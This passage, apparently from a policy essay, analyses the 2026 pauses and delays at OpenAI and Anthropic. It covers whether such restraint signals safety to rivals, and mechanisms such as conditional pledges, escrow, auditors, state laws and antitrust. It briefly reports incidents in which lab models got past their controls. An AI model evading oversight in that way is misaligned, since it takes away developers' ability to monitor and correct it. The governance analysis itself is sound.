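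OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as other problems emerged. This pause covered more of its work than the one in August. It had no announced end date, so it might have lasted for months, but it ended on 1 October, after eleven days.

A rival that wanted to match OpenAI would have had less than a week, hardly long enough to decide on a pause, let alone carry one out. OpenAI later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". It probably lost some ground, but outsiders can't check how much, and a lab with large computing resources might make up eleven days fairly quickly.

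Experts interviewed for *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили*, a report by the Russian business broadcaster BFM.ru, questioned whether OpenAI would let competitors gain time and thought publicity might be part of its motive for the pause. They were speaking before the pause ended. Its short length gives some support to their doubt about letting competitors gain time, but the pause would have been just as short if OpenAI had ended it as soon as the repairs were done.

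The US government did not follow OpenAI's lead. President Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and he meant to keep it there. That same week he had agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next frontier model from November to January. Pre-training is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he said no particular incident or concern had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

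Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that they came from the teams that build and run the company's most advanced models. The delay didn't affect the products Anthropic already sells.

Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese labs. If Anthropic led its nearest American rival by three months and its progress stopped completely for six weeks while the rival's continued, it would lose almost half that lead. The same delay would take away about 23 per cent of a six-month lead over Chinese labs, or 12 per cent of a twelve-month lead.

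The delay looks smaller given how fast Anthropic is moving. A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. If a lab worked at double speed but stopped entirely for six weeks of the year, it would make 92 weeks of progress at its old pace in the other 46 weeks, so it would still advance about 1.8 times as fast as in the previous year. Anthropic's progress won't stop entirely, since it can keep improving its existing models and running smaller experiments.

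Amodei also announced a trial waiting period. For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that "advances the frontier", the company won't use that model for research into making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei considers this a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

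This wait restrains the activity rivals have most reason to fear, but it slows Anthropic only slightly, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model made research 20 per cent faster, a 14-day wait would lose Anthropic between two and three days' work. A greedy lab could easily accept that loss. The rule would matter more if Anthropic later lengthened the wait, or if each new model made research several times faster.

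A rival can see that Anthropic hasn't released a new model, but not whether it has begun pre-training one. The company's embedded evaluators can check both the delay and the waiting period, so these promises are easier to believe than the summer pauses were.

### OpenAI's essay of the same day

Later on 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control of its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. They also complained that a lab has to decide whether to slow down without knowing what standards its rivals apply.

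Security seekers face this difficulty in the Stag Hunt. To address it, Altman and Brockman propose shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as a common measure of progress.

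Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should lie, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is a little harsh, since OpenAI could hardly set a shared limit by itself. But no lab has to do anything differently until someone settles these details.

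Anthropic announced a delay on the same day that OpenAI announced principles. Press accounts of OpenAI's essay mention its September pause, but no new delay to match Anthropic's. Anthropic had just stated what it was holding back, until when, and why, which was some of the information OpenAI said it lacked.

### Did other labs slow down?

Meta's public response to the August pause was close to a rejection. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) set OpenAI's announcement beside an essay by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who argued that superintelligent AI should reach as many individuals as possible instead of a few companies or governments. His argument is mainly about who should have the technology, so it doesn't strictly rule out slowing down. But Zuckerberg saw concentrated power as the greater danger, and a slowdown agreed among a few leading labs could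 seem to add to that danger.

Meta's conduct didn't suggest restraint either. At the end of September, *OpenAI刹车，Meta狂飙，AI竞赛的“胜负手”变了*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, contrasted OpenAI, which was slowing down for the second time in three months, with Meta, which was speeding ahead after a long slump. A lab that is behind has the most to gain when the leaders stop. But Meta may have been carrying out plans it had made long before.

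Google DeepMind and xAI made statements similar to the leaders', but neither has publicly delayed a model in response to a rival's pause. No Chinese developer is known to have done so either. The lack of announcements is weak evidence that these labs didn't pause, because Anthropic kept its own summer pause private for weeks, and Google could have done the same. But a secret pause couldn't have reassured anyone while it lasted. It is too early to judge the response to Anthropic's November delay, because other labs have had less than a week to react.

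Anthropic's November delay, two months after OpenAI's September pause, is the most likely example of one lab matching another's actions. But Anthropic said it delayed because of its own safety standards, and it had released a new model, Mythos 5.2, between the two events. If OpenAI's pause did influence Anthropic, the effect was slow.

So there is no clear case in 2026 of a lab slowing down because it believed a rival was showing restraint. That fits Gan's main three-lab example, in which a small slowdown by one lab leaves the others' pace unchanged. The 2026 pauses were small, and they were so short, and some became public so late, that even a rival eager to reciprocate would have had little chance to do so.

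### Why did the labs slow down?

How a rival should react also depends on why the lab slowed down. Incidents most naturally explain the pauses in the summer and in September. Each time, a lab found that its models could get past its controls, stopped the kind of work that had gone wrong, and restarted once it had better monitoring. An unnamed source told Axios that the July incident had begun a broader change in how labs thought about scaling up safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). OpenAI told reporters that its August safeguards were not a direct reaction to that one incident, but its own account lists the incident as one of two causes.

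A greedy lab would probably have paused as well, because a second incident could bring lawsuits, lost customers and harsher laws. Suppose a rival thinks a security seeker would pause after such an incident 95 per cent of the time and a greedy lab would do so 80 per cent of the time. If the rival was 50 per cent confident before the pause that the lab was a security seeker, it should be only 54 per cent confident afterwards.

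A rival could learn more from the November delay, since no new incident forced Anthropic to act. If a security seeker had a 30 per cent chance of announcing such a delay and a greedy lab only 10 per cent, the rival's confidence that Anthropic was a security seeker should rise from 50 to 75 per cent. But if a greedy lab also had good reasons to delay, and so a 25 per cent chance of announcing one, that confidence would reach only about 55 per cent. The sceptics' explanations are, in effect, reasons to raise the estimate of a greedy lab's chance.

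#### Protecting a lead

A leading lab might call for a slowdown to stay ahead. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give labs time without sacrificing commercial advantage or America's lead, and a rule that slows everyone equally tends to preserve the labs' current ranking. This motive would explain the call for a joint slowdown, but it fits the November delay poorly, because a lab that waits alone lets its rivals catch up. It also doesn't explain why Elon Musk supported Amodei's call, since xAI's models were not among the strongest.

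#### Pleasing investors

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, a record for a listing. Eleven days later it announced the delay, and its shares closed 15.9 per cent higher that day. A one-day rise can have many causes, but investors didn't punish the company. If investors reward caution, a greedy lab can also display it without losing money.

The timing of Anthropic's June appeal for labs to slow down had already attracted suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the appeal came days after the company had reportedly filed confidentially to go public. A sceptical timeline from The Next Web lists Anthropic withholding its most powerful model, calling for a coordinated slowdown, then releasing the model anyway.

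The dates don't settle the question. A company would have announced the delay before selling the shares if it wanted to impress buyers with its caution, or after the sale if it feared scaring them off. According to 钛媒体, Altman had already said before the September pause that OpenAI would not list in 2026, so an imminent share sale is an unlikely motive for that pause, though OpenAI still had private investors to think about.

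#### Keeping staff

Many of the people who signed the July letter build the models, and their employers can't easily replace them. OpenAI's head of ethics and several leaders of its safety work had recently left. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of the company's researchers would have left without a pause, and that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. A popular commentator, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, wondered on social media whether the pauses were a success for the letter.

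If staff pressure caused a lab to slow down, a rival learns little about the executives' motives but something useful about what constrains them. Even a greedy lab will hold back if racing would drive away its best researchers. This reassures rivals only as long as employees care enough to leave and know enough about their company's conduct to decide whether they should.

#### Hoping for rules

Amodei describes the November measures as a way to show that Anthropic believes in the principles he wants Congress to adopt, and as first steps towards following them voluntarily. A lab that has already accepted a burden can argue more persuasively that its rivals should have to accept it too. The moment may also have looked promising for legislation. Lotz reports that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions on AI were growing.

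The labs may instead have wanted to avoid rules they liked less. In August, American lawmakers were pushing harder to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to a news article posted by Rep. Lieu's office. A company that can show it already stops when necessary can argue against giving officials the power to stop it.

Whether a lab will give anything up before common rules exist shows whether it is seeking security or greedy. Wanting the rules doesn't show this, since both kinds of lab prefer mutual restraint to a race.

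#### Sincere restraint

By that standard, Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence of restraint so far. It had a stated length, used up part of a lead, and took staff away from the work that rivals fear most. Mowshowitz would still want more restraint. He agrees with Amodei that America's advantage over China leaves room for reasonable precautions. Amodei also concedes that a lab in second place can pull others towards better practices, though less strongly, which Mowshowitz takes as a reason to doubt that Anthropic needs to race for the lead. A lab that accepted his argument could wait much longer than six weeks.

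Freedman expects how long and how strongly the labs sustain their efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for them to verify alignment internally. Anthropic will face both in January, when it must decide whether its safety work has gone far enough to begin pre-training. If a competitor has nearly caught up by then and Anthropic still extends the delay, investor relations and the wish to protect a lead will be much less plausible explanations for it.

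## What would make a pledge costly and checkable enough to count as restraint?

Investor relations and staff pressure can explain some of what the labs did in 2026, so rivals need a way to tell a pledge that shows restraint from one that any lab would make. The theory suggests asking four questions:

1. Would a greedy lab refuse to make this pledge? In Kydd's model, observers learn a player's type only when the two types act differently.
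2. Could a rival detect a breach in time to respond? If so, it can afford to hold back even towards a lab it distrusts.
3. Would the pledge survive a change in the lab's lead, leadership or owners? Rosato's main objection to signals was that intentions change.
4. Can the lab afford to keep it if nobody follows? Montgomery warned that proving good intentions can leave a state exposed, and rivals won't believe a promise that would ruin the lab that made it.

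The more a pledge slows the labs down, the sooner each must be able to detect a breach by the other. Suppose two labs agree to work at half speed, and neither could easily close a gap equal to three months of full-speed work. A lab that secretly returns to full speed gains half a month of work on its rival every month, so the rival has six months to notice. If they had agreed to stop completely, the rival would have only three months.

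| Pledge | Would a greedy lab refuse? | Could rivals detect a breach in time? | Would it survive a change? | Can the lab afford it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause | Only if it could not withdraw later | Unlikely | No, Anthropic withdrew it | Not with a careless rival close behind |
| Anthropic's promise to delay while clearly ahead | Perhaps, if it expected a clear lead | Partly, but Anthropic judges its own lead | No, it lapses with the lead | Yes |
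| OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical threshold | No, it could write the standard that ends the halt | Unlikely | Only while OpenAI keeps the text | Yes, if the halt is short |
| The Seoul commitments | No | Yes for a missing framework, rarely for a crossed threshold | Doubtful, with no penalty for leaving | Yes for publishing, doubtful for stopping |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Perhaps | Yes, through its embedded evaluators | Probably, with only weeks to run | Yes |

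The six-week delay does best, largely because it is so short. A lab that wants to promise more has to make a breach easier to detect, more heavily penalized or impossible, or else avoid holding back alone.

### Small steps that rivals return

A lab could delay a model by two weeks and announce that it will add two more if a competitor also delays a model by two weeks within a month. The lab loses two weeks if nobody responds, but a matching delay gives both labs some reason to risk a longer one.

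Trust can build over several such exchanges. Suppose a lab thinks a security seeker would match a step 90 per cent of the time and a greedy lab 60 per cent of the time. If it starts 50 per cent confident that its competitor is a security seeker, one matched step raises its confidence to 60 per cent, a second to 69 per cent and a third to 77 per cent.

As in Kydd's model, a greedy lab could match every small step and cheat later, so the steps have to grow until matching them means giving up a real opportunity. That takes time, which the labs may not have if recursive self-improvement is close. They would also have to announce each step early enough for others to join, which they mostly failed to do with the pauses of 2026.

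### Conditional pledges with a neutral judge

Some measures would be expensive and useless for one lab to adopt alone. For these, AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks the companies' safety commitments, recommends that a lab pledge to act if it gets assurance that every other frontier lab will too, and explain how others could give that assurance. This condition protects a security seeker from being the only one to hold back. A greedy lab might also sign, so signing alone would reveal little about a lab's motives.

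Conditional pledges are weak when the lab itself decides whether the condition holds, as Anthropic does under its competitor clause. OpenAI's charter has a similar problem. It commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that the charter doesn't define which projects would qualify or how close they would have to be. Its only guidance is that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

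A neutral auditor could decide when labs must pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which each lab signs a contract with the same outside auditor, who tests all their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and the auditor notifies the other labs, which pause work on similar models. The labs resume only after investigating the danger and meeting set safety thresholds. The auditor could also hold the signed contracts until every lab had joined, so that none had to commit before the others.

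One lab that refused to join could then block the whole arrangement. A false alarm at one lab might also force all the others to stop. If each of five labs had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing a round of tests, there would be a 23 per cent chance that at least one did. A lab far behind might even welcome failing a test, because the leader would have to stop too. And the auditor can only test models it knows about.

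### Money in escrow

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds a deposit and returns it only if the depositor keeps its promise. In the worked example, a greedy lab scores 3 if both labs hold back and 5 if it cheats. If it has an even chance of getting caught, a deposit worth more than 4 makes cheating unprofitable. The greedy lab would then keep its promise, so its rival could safely hold back without knowing the greedy lab's motives, as it could with effective outside checks.

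Patell and Guest see three difficulties with escrow for governments. The depositor can wait until it has its assets back and then break its word. Because of the power shift problem, even a large deposit may come to seem trivial. And the depositor might become strong enough to take the deposit back by force.

Courts and police make theft of the deposit less of a worry with companies, but its size is a serious problem. Suppose Anthropic could raise its $1.3 trillion valuation by 5 per cent, or $65 billion, by secretly breaking a pledge. With an even chance of detection, the deposit would have to exceed $130 billion to deter this, more than the $81 billion Anthropic raised when it listed its shares.

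Computer chips might work better than cash as collateral. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. Because the owner can keep using the chips, it can leave them there indefinitely, and nobody has to decide when to return them. A lab could make the same arrangement, but its competitors would have to trust the host to act against a valuable customer.

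An automatic penalty would reduce the need for that trust. Patell and Guest cite the Iran nuclear deal, under which any participant could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council. Sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A similar rule for labs would make it harder for a lab that cheats to avoid punishment by lobbying, but it could also punish an honest lab after a false report.

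### Making the forbidden act impossible

An actor gives what Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee* when it makes its promise difficult or impossible to break later. They discuss building AI systems that lack a dangerous capability, or that refuse to use it no matter who asks. A lab might similarly train its models to refuse to help design more capable successors. If this worked, a new chief executive or impatient shareholders could not easily reverse it, so it would be more reliable than a deposit when a lab's motives changed.

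Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. Competitors would also have to verify that the lab's known models have the restriction and, as with other pledges, that the lab has no secret model without it. The restriction would have to carry over to every later model that the restricted ones helped to build. Patell and Guest also consider special hardware that limits what AI systems can do, but report that it may take several years to develop.

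A guarantee that stops developers from changing how a model behaves could be dangerous even if it worked, because they couldn't correct the model if its goals turned out to be wrong. A lab might therefore have to give up some safety to prove its restraint.

### Binding commitments with sanctions

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled whether labs should be free to refuse a pledge as long as those that sign and cheat are punished. Pairs of developers race towards a large prize under rules much like those of Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. Safe development has a cost, while Unsafe development has none and is *s* times as fast (*s* > 1). The developers also share a small income each round in proportion to their speed. A developer that always chooses Unsafe has a probability *r* of a disaster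 that wipes out everything it has gained.

Leave aside the small income and the cost of safety. Two Unsafe developers finish *s* times as fast as two Safe ones, so they earn *s* times as much per round, but they keep it only with probability 1 − *r*. The pair therefore does better with Safe development when *r* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. But a lone Unsafe developer beats a Safe one to the whole prize, so developers that copy whoever is doing best settle on Safe only when *r* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*). If Unsafe development is one and a half times as fast, there are three ranges:

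| Risk of disaster | What is best for the pair | What developers choose without commitments or sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Han and his co-authors then let the two developers agree beforehand to choose Safe. The agreement takes effect only if both sign. A developer that signs and then chooses Unsafe loses speed as a penalty. In one version of the model, its partner imposes the penalty and loses some speed too, while in another an outside institution imposes it. Developers that refuse to sign face no penalty. The simulated population of 100 can include signers that keep the agreement, signers that cheat, developers that openly refuse to sign, developers that act safely without signing, and, where partners impose the penalty, signers that punish cheaters.

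When the risk was low, developers that openly refused to sign did best. In the lower part of the middle range, signers that punished cheats prevailed, and at higher risks developers mostly acted safely without signing. Punishing every Unsafe developer, whether or not it had signed, gave worse results. Effective punishment discouraged risk-taking even where taking the risk benefited both developers, and weak punishment left much Unsafe development in the middle range. Voluntary commitments reduced both problems. However, when punishing greatly reduced the partner's own payoff, some signers got away with cheating. Sanctions from an outside institution produced similar results, though a smaller penalty worked less well in the middle range.

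Voluntary agreements work in this model because honest signers choose Unsafe when a partner won't commit, so a refuser can't exploit their caution. A conditional pledge protects a lab in the same way.

The model is too optimistic about frontier AI in two ways. In the model, as in the experiment, a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk, so the outcome Han and colleagues count as best for the pair might be terrible for everyone else. Partners in the model can also see a breach and slow the cheat down, but real labs have no obvious way to slow each other. The model supports letting labs opt out of a pledge when the danger is small and falls on them alone, but its support is much weaker when one lab's mistake could harm everybody.

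### How does law change the signal?

A government can impose penalties that competitors can't. But when the law requires every lab to do something, rivals learn less about a lab's motives by watching it comply.

Suppose a lab thinks its rival is equally likely to be a security seeker or greedy. It expects a security seeker to keep a voluntary pledge 90 per cent of the time and a greedy lab 20 per cent of the time, so the overall chance that the rival holds back is 55 per cent. That is too low if the lab needs to be two-thirds sure before it holds back too. Now suppose a law with serious penalties raises the two figures to 95 and 80 per cent. The chance rises to 87.5 per cent, and the lab can hold back. After seeing the rival comply with the law, the lab would be only 54 per cent confident that the rival was a security seeker, compared with 82 per cent if the rival had kept a voluntary pledge.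 It would be almost as unsure of the rival's motives as before, and those motives would matter again if the law lapsed.

Three states have passed laws on frontier AI. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the rules in New York and California, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers those in Illinois. The table compares the laws' main duties with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

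| Measure | Status | What it asks of companies |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and comply with it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | In force from the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
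| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | By 31 December, form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls; by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee review |

California makes a company's own written promise legally enforceable, although the company can still rewrite it. Whistleblower protection also makes employees somewhat more likely to report a breach. New York's shorter deadline should reveal incidents sooner, but a lab can break a promise to slow down without causing an incident. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, the same small sum as in California.

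Illinois does the most to help outsiders detect a breach, because it is the first state to require regular independent audits. But yearly audits may still be too infrequent. In the earlier example of two labs working at half speed, a lab that cheated for a year between audits would gain six months on its rival. Auditors would also need to check the pace of development, which none of the three laws limits.

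Making promises enforceable may also lead companies to promise less. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for regulators, it acknowledged that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. A company with a separate framework can keep its most demanding promises out of the document that regulators are most likely to enforce.

The White House Accord leaves enforcement to the companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented it as part of the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord's original text gave no dates. Stan reports that the deadlines came out of a December meeting between the six companies and the government's AI task force. Rivals will be able to check whether each company has named an auditor by the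 end of the month, but a greedy lab could name one without slowing down. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding. Binding commitments would be more dependable, but they still would not limit how fast the companies move.

### Can labs legally agree to slow down?

American competition law makes it risky for labs to set such a limit among themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these automatically, such as price-fixing, and judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Felstead warns that a court could see a coordinated pause as an agreement to restrict output, which courts usually condemn automatically.

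The antitrust risk of a pause depends on how labs arrange it. In his 2025 paper, Felstead finds little risk for a lab that pauses alone and considerable risk for labs that contract to pause together. If labs instead signed separate contracts with a shared auditor, one lab's failed test could still halt another lab's work. But if the auditor were independent and the tests objective, the labs might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason. Labs that pause because a law requires it do not violate antitrust law. The legally safest choices are therefore to pause alone or under a legal duty. However, pausing alone leaves a lab most exposed to its rivals, and a legally required pause reveals least about its motives.

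Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued them in September. They argue that the companies coordinated a slowdown largely on the day Amodei published his essay and the heads of the other three publicly agreed with him. The plaintiffs say they do not object to any company slowing down by itself.

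If a court accepted that public statements of support can amount to an agreement, labs would have to be careful even about offering to match each other's delays. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat merely anticipating and following a competitor as illegal. Matching a rival's pause without discussing it is therefore legally safer than promising to extend a pause if the rival joins, but the rival can rely on it less.

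Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would grant one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was also wary. He said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption want barriers that protect them from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

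The suspicion is reasonable, since greedy labs would also like permission to slow down together, especially if new rules kept newcomers out. But it is a stronger objection to a broad exemption than to a narrow one. Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many of them wanted official guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller says labs already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

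Existing law offers some models. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research by guaranteeing that courts will apply the rule of reason and by limiting damages, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress could amend it to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit, and undergo outside review. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also replace their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024 over Ferguson's dissent.

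Without waiting for either, labs could ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which officials explain how they would apply antitrust law to a particular proposal. A plan with one independent auditor, published tests and a fixed limit on each pause would have the best chance of approval. These features would also help competitors judge whether a lab was keeping its word.
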